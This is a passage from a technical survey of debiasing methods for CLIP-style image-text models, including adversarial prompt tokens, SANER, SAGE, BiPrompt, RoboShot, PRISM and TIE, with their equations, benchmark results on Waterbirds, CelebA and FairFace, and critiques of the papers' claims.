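The adversary learns to lower this loss while the tokens learn to raise it. The tokens could raise the first loss by making every query meaningless, so a second loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{itc}}$, keeps the text embeddings useful. It is CLIP's contrastive loss on ordinary photographs and their captions, except that $g([p,c_i])$, the embedding of caption $c_i$ with the same tokens in front, replaces the plain caption embedding $y_i$. A weight of 0.05 balances the two losses.

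The adversary trains alone for two epochs. After that, the tokens and the adversary take turns of ten batches each. One update of the tokens goes like this:

1. Embed a batch of labelled faces, and embed the queries with the current tokens in front.
2. Score every face against every query, give the scores to the adversary and compute $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$.
3. Embed a batch of captioned photographs from the Flickr30k dataset, again with the tokens in front of the captions, and compute $\mathcal{L}_{\text{itc}}$.
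4. Move the tokens so that $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ rises and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{itc}}$ falls.

During the adversary's turn, the tokens stay fixed and the adversary trains on the new scores. A run takes about three hours on one graphics card.

### Less skew, and what it costs

The table gives results for CLIP ViT-B/16. MaxSkew measures gender imbalance among the first 1,000 FairFace results. Recall is the percentage of Flickr30k captions for which the right photograph is among the first five results. The last three rows show three strengths of CLIP-clip, an earlier method that deletes the coordinates most associated with gender.

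| Model | MaxSkew@1000 | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.233 | 85.9 |
| Tokens, adversary only | 0.073 | 64.2 |
| Tokens, contrastive loss only | 0.247 | 90.6 |
| Tokens, both losses | 0.113 | 88.5 |
| CLIP-clip, mild | 0.122 | 82.6 |
| CLIP-clip, medium | 0.073 | 78.5 |
| CLIP-clip, strong | 0.056 | 63.7 |

For a single query, the unedited model's skew would mean that 631 of the first 1,000 people are of the more common gender. Training against the adversary alone would reduce that to 538, but it lowers recall by more than 21 points, and CLIP-clip reaches the same skew with a much smaller loss. Adding the contrastive loss restores recall but raises the count to 560. The jointly trained tokens score higher than the original model at retrieval only because they were trained on Flickr30k captions. They score about two points lower than tokens trained the same way without an adversary.

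Much of the performance loss in the adversary-only version comes from inserting the tokens, not from training them. Adding two untrained tokens lowers recall from 85.9% to 70.1% and accuracy on CIFAR, a set of small labelled pictures, from 66.5% to 59.4%. Adversarial training then lowers CIFAR accuracy to 54.3%. Berg and colleagues conclude that the tokens shift the text away from what the encoder has learned. Knowing the skew for the untrained tokens would help separate the effect of vaguer queries from that of training.

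The tokens work less well away from their training data. UTKFace is another set of labelled faces, about a quarter the size of FairFace. NDKL, a second measure of skew, compares the mix of genders with an even one at every depth of the ranking and gives more weight to the top. The changes relative to unedited CLIP, for tokens trained without the contrastive loss, are:

| Tokens trained on | MaxSkew, FairFace | MaxSkew, UTKFace | NDKL, FairFace | NDKL, UTKFace |
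|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | −69% | −37% | −73% | +17% |
| UTKFace | −8% | −35% | +4% | −3% |

The UTKFace percentages represent small absolute changes, because MaxSkew there was only 0.034 before any edit. Tokens trained on UTKFace barely change the skew on FairFace, where there is far more to remove.

Tokens trained on gender labels also lower the race skew on FairFace by 40%, from 0.549 to about 0.33. Berg and colleagues find this encouraging, but we would also expect it if the tokens work partly by making the query less specific instead of removing gender from it. The loss of recall also suggests this.

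Adversarial training is much less stable when it can change more of the model. When Berg and colleagues fine-tuned layers of the text encoder against the adversary, MaxSkew rose to 0.691. The maximum for two genders is log 2, or 0.693, so nearly all of the first 1,000 results had the same gender. A newly trained adversary could easily predict gender from such scores, so one adversary's failure to predict it during training doesn't guarantee that the information is gone.

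### The case against WEAT

Berg and colleagues chose ranking measures after trying the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which researchers had used for word vectors. WEAT compares two sets of concepts, $C_1$ and $C_2$ (career and family, for instance), with two groups, $A_1$ and $A_2$. Here the concepts are text embeddings and the groups are photographs of men and women. For a concept $c$, let

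$$s(c)=\operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A_1}\cos(c,a)-\operatorname*{mean}_{a\in A_2}\cos(c,a)$$

The effect size is the mean of $s$ over $C_1$ minus its mean over $C_2$, divided by the standard deviation of $s$ over both sets. A positive value means the first set of concepts is more strongly associated with the first group than the second set is.

On CLIP, even small changes in the sentence template could flip the sign of the WEAT effect, on both FairFace and UTKFace. Berg and colleagues suggest that WEAT fails because its designers meant it for single words, and they cite an earlier study in which a version for whole sentences failed for similar reasons. They found MaxSkew and NDKL consistent across models, datasets and templates.

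WEAT's unstable sign is a good reason not to rely on it here. But the comparison is too favourable to the ranking measures, because they don't measure the direction of bias. If one template favours men and another favours women by the same amount, MaxSkew is identical for both. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that NDKL doesn't distinguish between two searches with opposite biases.

### Labels without a name, words without labels

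Chuang and colleagues specify the attribute in sentences that anyone can read and criticise, whereas Berg and colleagues specify it with labelled photographs and use text only for the queries. Berg and colleagues therefore avoid the problem of finding the right words for gender. But nobody can inspect the two trained vectors to see what they remove, and the method can't be used for an attribute without labelled images.

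The queries matter too, as Hirota, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SANER*, found when they reran both methods on a wider range of searches. Berg and colleagues had trained and tested with adjectives such as "smart". Hirota's team added occupations ("doctor") and activities ("cooking"). These are gender MaxSkew scores on FairFace with ViT-B/16:

| Method | Adjectives | Occupations | Activities |
|---|---|---|---|
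| Unedited | 0.229 | 0.337 | 0.195 |
| Learned tokens (Berg) | 0.123 | 0.299 | 0.200 |
| Projection (Chuang) | 0.154 | 0.374 | 0.150 |
| SANER | 0.089 | 0.145 | 0.077 |

The learned tokens nearly halve the skew for adjectives, but they hardly reduce it for occupations and don't reduce it for activities. Naming the bias explicitly doesn't guarantee an improvement either, since projection makes the skew for occupations worse.

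SANER, their own method, needs words for the attribute but no labels. From the caption "A woman is eating salad" it makes a neutral version with "person", plus a female and a male version. A small network $r$ then corrects the neutral caption's embedding $z$ to $h=z+r(z)$, and training makes $h$ equally similar to the other two embeddings, $y_f$ and $y_m$. The loss is the standard deviation of the similarities, which for one caption and two genders comes to

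$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big|\cos(h,y_f)-\cos(h,y_m)\big|$$

This has the same aim as the closed-form calibration in the previous section, but uses 170,624 captions instead of a few hand-written pairs. Two further losses keep the corrected embeddings of the original captions close to their old values and to the embeddings of their photographs. Some of those captions state gender, such as "A woman is eating salad", so SANER learns to preserve gender where the text states it. Hirota and colleagues tested this with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that uses CLIP's text encoder. When prompts asked for a "female" member of an occupation, all the pictures showed women with SANER, compared with 58% with projection. SANER lowered ImageNet accuracy only from 65.4% to 65.2%, while Berg's tokens lowered it to 64.1%.

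Training takes five hours on one A100 graphics card and requires captioned photographs but no attribute labels. The variety of the captions seems to matter. With half the captions and the same number of training steps, the skew for occupations was 0.194 instead of 0.145.

SANER still depends on how well a word list covers the attribute. The published gender list includes "waitress" and "cowboy" but not "policeman" or "chairwoman", so a caption with either of the missing words is treated as neutral even though it specifies a gender. For age, SANER adds only "young" and "old" to captions, and the skew for adjectives falls only from 1.111 to 0.960. Both scores exceed 0.693, the maximum possible with two groups, so FairFace must use more than two age groups.

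None of these edits change the image embeddings, but *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (2024) reports social bias in both image and text embeddings. Hirota and colleagues also suggest working on the image encoder next, since SANER's skew remains above zero.

### SAGE: choosing a prompt by its margin

SAGE (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) needs no training, no labels and no name for the bias. It uses only the class names and 80 general templates, such as "a photo of a {label}". For each photograph, it fills every template with every class name and calculates the similarity between the photograph and each resulting prompt. A template's separation score is its highest class similarity minus its lowest. SAGE classifies the photograph with the template that has the largest score.

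SAGE raises worst-group accuracy, averaged over five models, from 36.7% to 44.9% on Waterbirds and from 75.3% to 80.6% on CelebA. On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, it raises worst-group accuracy from 27.6% to 47.8%, just below the 48.1% that Ye and colleagues measured for RoboShot, which needs a description of the spurious attribute. But with ALIGN, another image-text model, SAGE lowers worst-group accuracy from 50.0% to 47.0%.

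Part of the improvement on Waterbirds doesn't come from the separation score, since a template chosen at random reaches 40.1% on average, which accounts for about two fifths of the gain. With ResNet-50, a random template (45.8%) and the average of all 80 templates (48.4%) both beat SAGE's choice (41.3%). On CelebA, a random template gives no gain on average, so choosing by score does seem to give better prompts there. Ye and colleagues also report that templates with higher scores tend to have better worst-group accuracy, but they tested this only on CelebA.

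They argue that a biased prompt brings the scores of the two classes close together. This is doubtful, because a strong shortcut can also push them far apart. In the toy space, the landbird on water has embedding (−0.36, 0.80, 0.48). One template might produce class prompts without any background, (0.60, 0, 0.80) for waterbird and (−0.60, 0, 0.80) for landbird. These classify the photograph correctly, with a separation of 0.43. Another template might produce prompts that include the background, (0.36, 0.48, 0.80) and (−0.36, −0.48, 0.80). These misclassify it as a waterbird, but SAGE would choose them because their separation is wider, at 0.51. The proof in fact assumes that the correct class has a probability near zero when the bias is present, which implies a wide separation.

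### BiPrompt: re-centring the classes and hiding the background

Gupta, Das and Sethi (2026), in *BiPrompt*, raise the same objection to an older method that trusts confident predictions: a water background can make a model confident and wrong. Their own method adapts to each test photograph with a few gradient steps, and edits both sides of the comparison. On the text side, it moves each class embedding $y_c$ towards the mean $\bar y$ of all the classes:

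$$\hat y_c=\alpha y_c+(1-\alpha)\bar y$$

where $\alpha$ is learned. On the image side, Grad-CAM, a technique that maps which parts of a picture influence a prediction, splits the photograph into foreground and background. Training then asks for the same prediction from the foreground as from the whole picture, and for an unrelated prediction from the background. (The published loss has the opposite sign for the background term, so minimising it as printed would make those two predictions more alike.)

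With ViT-B/32, BiPrompt raises worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 40.0% to 66.6% and average accuracy from 67.7% to 79.9%. SEraser, the 2025 method that BiPrompt extends, already achieves most of the worst-group gain, reaching 65.3%. It tunes a prompt until the model has low confidence in its predictions for background regions. With BLIP-2, a different vision-language model, BiPrompt raises worst-group accuracy from 28.2% to 35.5% but lowers average accuracy by 1.4 points.

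Gupta and colleagues don't test the text step separately. On Waterbirds, the formula alone can't change a prediction when $\alpha$ is positive, because it adds the same vector to both class embeddings and multiplies the difference between them by $\alpha$. Rescaling to length 1 doesn't alter this, because two class embeddings of equal length still have equal lengths after the shift. The improvement must come from the image side or from some other part of the adaptation.

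BiPrompt doesn't need the background to be named, but in the Waterbirds experiment, Gupta and colleagues used SAM, a separate segmentation model, to isolate and erase it. This works for a shortcut that occupies its own region of the image, as water does, but a person's gender in a photograph of their hair has no separate region to erase.

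## Language-model lists of harmful and helpful features

Chuang and colleagues had to know that backgrounds were the problem before they could write prompts about them. RoboShot, a method by Adila and colleagues, uses a language model to identify such problems. The user supplies only the class names, and the language model separately lists spurious and real differences between the classes. RoboShot then removes the spurious features from each photograph's embedding and amplifies the real ones.

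### From two questions to an edited embedding

The two requests to ChatGPT are "List the biased/spurious differences between [classes]" and "List the true visual differences between [classes]". For Waterbirds, ChatGPT might answer the first with "water background" and "land background", and the second with "short beak" and "long beak". Subtracting one phrase's embedding from the other's in each pair, then scaling the result to length 1, gives one direction.

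Directions from the same list often overlap, so RoboShot replaces each list with an orthonormal basis, a set of perpendicular vectors of length 1 that have the same span. Let $v_1,\dots,v_S$ be the basis for the harmful list and $u_1,\dots,u_R$ the basis for the helpful one. The steps for a photograph's embedding $x$ are:

1. For each harmful direction, replace $x$ with $x-(x\cdot v_j)\,v_j$ and rescale it to length 1.
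2. For each helpful direction, replace $x$ with $x+(x\cdot u_k)\,u_k$.
3. Choose the class whose prompt embedding has the largest dot product with the result.

The rescaling never changes the predicted class. Leaving it out, and writing $V$ and $U$ for the matrices whose columns are the two bases, the whole edit is

$$\hat x=(I+UU^\top)(I-VV^\top)\,x$$

The right-hand factor is an orthogonal projection that removes the part of $x$ in the harmful span. The left-hand factor then doubles the part that remains in the helpful span. Because the two spans are not perpendicular, this doubling can restore some of what the projection removed. For example, if the direction for "webbed feet" partly overlaps with the direction for water, amplifying it also changes the water component.

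Without orthogonalisation, boosting can amplify the same direction repeatedly. Suppose ten pairs of phrases give nearly the same direction. Removing that direction ten times has the same effect as removing it once, but doubling the component ten times multiplies it by 1,024. This matters most with many classes, because RoboShot then pairs the answers for every combination of classes. On PACS, which has seven kinds of object in photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, worst-group accuracy with CLIP ViT-B/32 falls from 86.3% to 33.0% without orthogonalisation. On Waterbirds, which has only two classes, omitting orthogonalisation raises worst-group accuracy from 54.4% to 62.5%.

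### A landbird over water

Adila and colleagues illustrate the method with two perpendicular concepts, water (with land as its negative) and landbird (with waterbird as its negative). A photograph of a landbird over water has the embedding

$$x=0.7\,z_{\text{water}}+0.3\,z_{\text{landbird}}$$

The waterbird prompt is $0.4\,z_{\text{water}}+0.6\,z_{\text{waterbird}}$, and the landbird prompt is its negative. The photograph's dot product is $0.28-0.18=0.10$ with the waterbird prompt and $-0.10$ with the landbird prompt, so the classifier wrongly predicts "waterbird".

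The harmful direction from the language model is slightly off target, at $v=0.9\,z_{\text{water}}+0.1\,z_{\text{landbird}}$. Since $x\cdot v=0.66$ and $v\cdot v=0.82$, removal subtracts $0.805\,v$ and leaves

$$\hat x=-0.024\,z_{\text{water}}+0.220\,z_{\text{landbird}}$$

The scores are now −0.14 for waterbird and 0.14 for landbird, and the prediction flips to the correct class. Boosting along $0.1\,z_{\text{water}}+0.9\,z_{\text{landbird}}$ then doubles the landbird component to 0.434, which widens the margin but doesn't change the prediction.

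If a less accurate list gives $v=0.8\,z_{\text{water}}+0.4\,z_{\text{landbird}}$, removal leaves $0.02\,z_{\text{water}}-0.04\,z_{\text{landbird}}$, and the photograph is still misclassified as a "waterbird", with a score of 0.032. The same boost as before raises that score to 0.053. Boosting amplifies a component whatever its sign, so it can't correct an error that remains after removal.

### What the theorems assume

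The theory uses the model of perpendicular concepts from the first section, with $k$ concepts in all. Each direction from the language model has a fixed weight $\gamma_{s,s}$ on one target concept, and random weights with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ on all the others. Let $\alpha_s$ be the photograph's weight on concept $s$ before the edit and $A_s$ its weight afterwards. For a harmful concept, Theorem 4.1 gives

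$$|\mathbb{E}A_s|\le\left|\frac{(k-1)\,\alpha_s\sigma^2}{\gamma_{s,s}^2}\right|+\left|\sum_{t\ne s}\frac{\alpha_s\sigma^2}{\gamma_{t,t}^2}\right|$$

where the sum runs over the other listed directions, harmful and helpful. In words, the less noise a direction contains relative to its target, the less of the harmful concept survives on average, and with no noise none survives. For a helpful concept $r$, Theorem 4.2 gives

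$$\mathbb{E}A_r\;\ge\;\alpha_r+\frac{\alpha_r}{1+(k-1)\,\sigma^2/\gamma_{r,r}^2}$$

so boosting increases the helpful weight, and exactly doubles it if there is no noise. This theorem also assumes that the photograph's harmful weights are zero or negative, although the weight in the worked example is +0.7.

The proof of Theorem 4.2 appears to use the wrong weight for one term. A noisy harmful direction also removes a little of the helpful concept, and the proof weights that term by $\alpha_s$ instead of $\alpha_r$. The true lower bound is therefore slightly lower, by an amount that shrinks as $\sigma^2$ shrinks.

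The bounds also weaken as the number of concepts grows. With 101 concepts, a target weight of 1 and stray weights of typical size 0.1, the first term in Theorem 4.1 already equals $|\alpha_s|$, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any reduction. The appendix gives a tighter bound for removal alone, with a first term half that size. In a simulation with only three concepts, RoboShot worked well when the noise was below about 10–20% of the target weight.

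A more basic problem is that the theorems assume the language model has sorted the features correctly, which is what a user most needs to know. They treat each direction in the harmful list as a truly harmful concept plus noise, and likewise for the helpful list. If the language model wrongly lists "webbed feet" as a spurious difference, the same algebra shows that RoboShot will remove that feature. The theorems also assume that the noise averages to zero, but a tilt like the one in the toy space is systematic. If every phrase about water leans towards waterbirds, adding more phrases won't cancel the tilt.

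### Results on five datasets

Adila and colleagues tested four general models: two versions of CLIP, plus ALIGN and AltCLIP, which are similar image-text models. VLCS contains five kinds of object from four photo collections, and its groups are the collections. The table gives worst-group accuracy before and after RoboShot, in per cent:

| Dataset | CLIP ViT-B/32 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | ALIGN | AltCLIP |
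|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 27.9 → 54.4 | 27.3 → 45.2 | 50.3 → 41.0 | 35.8 → 54.8 |
| CelebA | 72.7 → 80.5 | 74.3 → 82.6 | 77.2 → 83.4 | 79.7 → 77.2 |
| PACS | 82.1 → 86.3 | 79.8 → 83.9 | 77.1 → 73.8 | 82.6 → 89.5 |
| VLCS | 20.5 → 33.0 | 4.2 → 12.6 | 33.0 → 39.8 | 24.7 → 25.0 |

On a fifth dataset, chest X-rays that may show a collapsed lung, RoboShot raised the worst-group accuracy of a medical version of CLIP from 28.9% to 41.6%. Worst-group accuracy rose in 14 of the 17 cases, and the average change across all 17 was a gain of 7.4 points. The 15.98% figure in the abstract also includes text classification, and it measures RoboShot against several baselines.

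The abstract also calls the loss of overall accuracy trivial, which is not true of Waterbirds. Average accuracy there falls from 88.7% to 79.9% with ViT-L/14, from 90.1% to 78.5% with AltCLIP, and from 72.0% to 50.9% with ALIGN. The gap between ALIGN's average and worst-group accuracy narrows from 21.7 to 9.9 points, but only because its average accuracy drops nearly to chance.

Adila and colleagues traced the ALIGN failure to its text encoder. In a plot of the embeddings, the harmful and helpful directions for Waterbirds were indistinguishable, so removing the harmful directions also removed much of the helpful ones. The method could therefore fail even if the words in both lists were right.

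A simpler way to use the correct name of a spurious feature is to put it in the class prompts, giving the classifier four options such as "waterbird with land background". On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy to 43.5% with ViT-B/32 but lowered it with the other three models, including a drop from 50.3% to 5.8% with ALIGN. RoboShot did better than these prompts with all four models, even though the prompts named the true spurious feature.

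Words that name the right attribute can still remove little of the shortcut if they don't cover the attribute fully. In a separate Waterbirds experiment, Adila and colleagues removed the direction obtained from just "land" and "water", which raised worst-group accuracy from 29.6% to 31.5%. They then asked a language model for an exhaustive list of concepts related to each word and averaged each list's embeddings. Removing the direction between the two averages gave a worst-group accuracy of 55.1%, though average accuracy fell from 87.1% to 78.8%.

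### Which list does the work

Running each half of RoboShot alone shows which list produces the gain. These are worst-group accuracies:

| Dataset and model | Unedited | Removal only | Boosting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | 27.9 | 50.4 | 30.2 | 54.4 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 27.3 | 35.8 | 29.8 | 45.2 |
| CelebA, ViT-B/32 | 72.7 | 81.5 | 71.3 | 80.5 |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 74.3 | 82.8 | 73.1 | 82.6 |
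| PACS, ViT-B/32 | 82.1 | 83.7 | 84.2 | 86.3 |
| VLCS, ViT-B/32 | 20.5 | 22.7 | 29.5 | 33.0 |
| Chest X-rays, BiomedCLIP | 28.9 | 41.8 | 21.8 | 41.6 |

On the two-class tasks, most of the gain comes from the harmful list. Boosting alone adds two or three points on Waterbirds and lowers worst-group accuracy on CelebA and the X-rays. Boosting helps more on Waterbirds after removal, adding 9.4 points with ViT-L/14. This makes sense if an unedited image embedding contains so much background that doubling a few bird features changes little.

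On PACS and VLCS, the pattern is reversed, and boosting helpful features works better than removing harmful ones. In VLCS, the spurious attribute is the collection that a photograph came from, which a language model cannot infer from the class names alone ("bird, car, chair, dog, person"). The gain there probably comes from better descriptions of the objects, so it provides little evidence about whether language can describe spurious attributes.

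Adila and colleagues report that boosting is quite effective on CelebA because a language model can easily describe the visual features. Their evidence is that boosting raises the average margin, the difference between the scores of the correct and incorrect classes. But for both CLIP models, boosting slightly lowers worst-group accuracy, with or without removal. The average margin can rise while accuracy falls if photographs near the decision boundary shift toward the wrong class.

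RoboShot also has a trained version for users with unlabelled training images and a small labelled validation set. It starts from RoboShot's edit and learns a matrix $\Pi$ that minimises the average of $(\Pi x)\cdot v_j$ minus the average of $(\Pi x)\cdot u_k$. This raised worst-group accuracy from 80.5% to 83.4% on CelebA and from 54.5% to 55.2% on Waterbirds. As printed, the loss keeps falling as $(\Pi x)\cdot v_j$ drops below zero, so if $v_j$ points from land to water, training can push every photograph's embedding further towards land. Learning rates below one millionth and choosing the best model on the validation set probably stop this from going too far.

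### Weaker language models

RoboShot needs a language model that can tell a spurious difference from a real one. Adila and colleagues replaced ChatGPT with three weaker models and concluded that RoboShot still outperforms the unedited classifier. Their own results for ViT-B/32 don't support this as a general claim (worst-group accuracy, with results below the unedited model in bold):

| Source of the lists | Waterbirds | CelebA | PACS | VLCS |
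|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 27.9 | 72.7 | 82.1 | 20.5 |
| ChatGPT | 54.4 | 80.5 | 86.3 | 33.0 |
| Flan-T5 | 32.4 | **68.2** | **80.3** | 20.5 |
| GPT-2 | 39.9 | 74.1 | **74.0** | 26.1 |
| LLaMA | 36.5 | 82.0 | **71.9** | **18.2** |

Five of the twelve results with weaker models are below the baseline, and one equals it. On PACS, all three models lower accuracy on the worst group, LLaMA by more than ten points. The conclusion holds on Waterbirds, but the gains there are much smaller than with ChatGPT.

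The models differed in their prompts as well as their strength. Flan-T5 and GPT-2 completed phrases such as "[class] typically" for the harmful list and "a characteristic of [class]:" for the helpful one. These phrases call for nearly the same completions, so a real feature could easily end up in the harmful list. The theorems would then predict harm, because RoboShot would remove a feature the classifier needs.

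### PRISM: generated scenes and a learned matrix

*PRISM* (Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues) uses the language model to write whole scenes. It first asks the model for potential bias attributes, given the class prompts, and then for scene descriptions with two blanks, one for the class and one for the attribute. Filling the blanks in every combination gives sentences such as "a waterbird by a lake", "a waterbird in a forest" and "a landbird by a lake". These sentences form counterfactual prompt pairs like those Chuang and colleagues wrote by hand.

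The second stage learns a matrix $P$ by gradient descent. Let $q_{a,y}$ be the embedding, after multiplication by $P$, of a description with attribute $a$ and class $y$. Apart from a constant factor, the loss is

$$\sum_{y}\sum_{a\ne a'}\big(1-q_{a,y}\cdot q_{a',y}\big)+\sum_{a}\sum_{y\ne y'}\max\big(0,\;q_{a,y}\cdot q_{a,y'}-m\big)$$

The first term pulls together descriptions of the same class in different settings, such as a waterbird by a lake and one in a forest. On its own, it would allow a matrix that maps every sentence to the same point. The second term prevents this by penalising descriptions of a waterbird and a landbird in the same setting if their similarity exceeds the margin $m$. Calibration avoids the same collapse by staying close to a fixed projection. The classifier applies $P$ to both the photographs and the class prompts. Molahasani and colleagues call $P$ a projection,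 but the loss does not require it to delete a subspace and leave the rest unchanged.

PRISM-mini skips the training. It takes a list of attributes from the language model and applies the orthogonal projection of Chuang and colleagues to the attributes' embeddings. The table gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy. PRISM's CelebA results use GPT-4o as the language model. The last row comes from the same comparison.

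| Method | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 36.4 / 89.3 | 72.8 / 87.6 | 38.3 / 92.8 | 75.8 / 82.4 |
| PRISM-mini | 69.5 / 92.6 | 82.6 / 84.4 | 62.0 / 91.7 | 70.3 / 79.2 |
| PRISM | 84.2 / 93.6 | 84.0 / 86.9 | 70.2 / 91.9 | 83.3 / 89.0 |
| Projection and calibration | 68.8 / 84.5 | 76.1 / 86.2 | 74.0 / 78.7 | 82.2 / 84.4 |

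PRISM raises worst-group accuracy in every column, including by almost 48 points on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14. PRISM-mini is less consistent, and on CelebA with ResNet-50 it does worse than leaving the embeddings unedited. With ViT-L/14 on CelebA, however, its language-model list reaches 82.6%, compared with 71.1% when the same formula uses prompts handwritten by someone who knows the benchmark.

PRISM's gains over its own unedited model are more reliable than its lead over other methods. Molahasani and colleagues report the same calibration figures that Chuang and colleagues published, and seem to have copied them instead of rerunning the method. On Waterbirds with ResNet-50, Molahasani and colleagues report that calibration lowers average accuracy by 14.1 points, but that figure compares an unedited average of 92.8% in one set-up with an edited average of 78.7% in another. In the original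 set-up, calibration raised the average slightly. A later section covers independent tests of PRISM and RoboShot on images with two shortcuts.

### Do biases in text match biases in images?

Molahasani and colleagues argue that a language model can find spurious attributes because it learns which words occur together. If "camel" often appears near "desert", the model gives "desert" a high probability after "camel", whether or not deserts define camels. This explains how the model could suggest deserts, but "hump" is also likely after "camel", so co-occurrence alone can't separate spurious attributes from real ones.

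They tested whether text contains the same bias as images by running the zero-shot classifier on scene descriptions of birds. The worst group scored 33.1% for descriptions and 38.3% for photographs, which they took as confirmation. The accuracies by group agree less well:

| Group (class and background) | Photographs | Scene descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| First | 99.0 | 100 |
| Second | 87.6 | 33.1 |
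| Third | 38.3 | 41.9 |
| Fourth | 59.8 | 96.8 |

The classifier does worst on the second group when tested on text, but it classifies 87.6% of that group's photographs correctly. Someone who diagnosed the model from sentences alone would correctly suspect the background but be wrong about which birds the model misclassifies most often.

The choice of language model also matters a great deal for PRISM. With lists from five models, worst-group accuracy on CelebA with ViT-L/14 was:

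| Language model | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 72.8 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3.2 | 58.9 | 90.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 (8B) | 68.3 | 89.2 |
| o1 | 77.9 | 83.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 81.6 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4o | 84.0 | 86.9 |

The two lists that lower worst-group accuracy give the highest average accuracy. Projection alone shows the same pattern on CelebA with ResNet-50. The best margin was 0.6 on both datasets, but selecting it by worst-group accuracy requires photographs with group labels.

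### Replacing the features with random words

An improvement after adding a list of features doesn't show that the meaning of the features caused it. In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested this for a related method by Menon and Vondrick, which adds descriptions from GPT-3 to the class name. That method scores a photograph against prompts such as "a photo of a waffle, which has a round shape" and averages the similarities for each class. Roth and colleagues replaced the descriptions with random words and strings of characters. These are average accuracies over eight datasets with CLIP ViT-B/32:

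| Text after the class name | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.34 |
| GPT-3 descriptions of the class | 58.56 |
| Random words and characters | 58.57 |
| The same random set of GPT-3 descriptions for every class | 58.16 |
| GPT-3 descriptions of a different class | 55.03 |

Random text raised accuracy as much as real descriptions did, probably because every prompt contains the class name, and averaging over many versions of the prompt gives a steadier estimate of the class. Descriptions of the wrong class lowered accuracy, though, so CLIP doesn't ignore the added words. Broad categories were more useful than details. Adding "food" or "land use" to the class prompts raised accuracy to 58.96% without averaging.

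Ma, Rietdorf and colleagues (2024), in *Does VLM Classification Benefit from LLM Description Semantics?*, removed the averaging effect by allowing the class name in only one prompt. Descriptions from a language model then performed about as well as randomly assigned ones, and worse on two datasets. Even with the best weighting between class name and descriptions, the language model's descriptions added only 0.1 points on ImageNet and nothing on a dataset of textures, but 2.4 points on satellite images.

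With no weight on the class name, the language model's descriptions reached 11.65% accuracy on ImageNet, while random ones reached 0.08%, about the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. So the descriptions contain some information, but much less than the class name. Ma and colleagues also used labelled reference images to select the descriptions that best separated the classes, and these reached 50.10%. That figure overstates how well the descriptions work alone, because the selection method chooses among three classes that CLIP has already shortlisted by name. When the class name counted too, selected descriptions beat the language model's own lists on all seven datasets, by up to 6.6 points, but selecting them requires labelled images.

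Newer work also finds that accuracy is a poor guide to whether descriptions are meaningful. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) removed the class names from several sets of descriptions and represented each photograph by its similarity to every description. They then checked whether photographs had the same nearest neighbours as in DINOv2, a model trained on images alone. Randomised descriptions gave accuracy comparable to meaningful ones, but their neighbours matched DINOv2's much less well. However, random samples of real descriptions scored below random characters on this measure, so it doesn't reflect meaning alone. *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees* (2025) analyses changes to labels and descriptions, and suggests that CLIP relies mainly on the label and makes little use of details such as "fluffy tails" or "blue eyes".

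RoboShot's helpful list consists of details like these, including long and short beaks. But the random-word results don't apply directly to RoboShot, because it doesn't average over prompts that contain the class name. It moves the photograph's embedding along a few directions, and most random directions would have almost no effect. In a space with 512 dimensions, as in ViT-B/32, doubling the component along a uniformly random direction changes the difference between two class scores by 1/512 of its value on average. But differences between random phrases are not uniformly random, and Dai and Joshi's experiment with a meaningless string showed how much effect a text vector can have even when the text names nothing relevant.

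Adila and colleagues don't report a run with random words. A suitable control would leave the harmful list unchanged and replace the helpful pairs, first with the same number of unrelated pairs and then with the helpful list from another dataset. This would be most informative on PACS and VLCS, where boosting helps more than removal, and on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, where boosting adds 9.4 points after removal. On CelebA, boosting produces no gain to explain with either CLIP model.

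## Moving image embeddings along text directions at test time

RoboShot removes a different amount from each photograph's embedding, depending on how far the embedding extends along the harmful direction. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot Multimodal Models* (Lu, Chai and Wang, 2025) introduces TIE, which subtracts the same vector from the embedding of every photograph with the same background. TIE needs no training or language model, but the user has to write a prompt for each value of the spurious attribute.

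### How large the shift should be

For each background $a$, TIE embeds a prompt such as "a photo with a water background" and scales the result to length 1, which gives the direction $v_a$. A photograph's embedding $x$ then becomes

$$x-\lambda_a v_a,\qquad \lambda_a=\mathbb{E}[x\cdot v_a]$$

where the average runs over photographs with background $a$. The class prompts stay as they were.

The derivation uses a simple model in which one coordinate of the embedding depends on the background, another on the class, and the rest are noise. Let $w$ be the classifier's weight vector and $\mu_{y,a}$ the centre of the group with class $y=\pm1$ and background $a$. Shifting all the water photographs towards "landbird" makes the classifier more accurate on landbirds and less accurate on waterbirds. The sum of the two accuracies is highest when the centres lie equally far from the decision boundary,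 on opposite sides. For a shift $s_a$, this means

$$w\cdot(\mu_{1,a}+s_a)=-\,w\cdot(\mu_{-1,a}+s_a)$$

One solution is $s_a=-\tfrac12(\mu_{1,a}+\mu_{-1,a})$, which cancels the average background coordinate. Lu and colleagues conclude that the best shift runs along the spurious direction. But the condition restricts only $w\cdot s_a$, so any shift with the same value would give the same accuracy.

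With two classes, the shift lowers the difference between their scores, $(\beta_1-\beta_0)\cdot x$, by $\lambda_a(\beta_1-\beta_0)\cdot v_a$. This amount is the same for every photograph with background $a$, so a photograph full of water gets the same correction as one with a small pond. TIE is therefore equivalent to using a separate decision threshold for each background.

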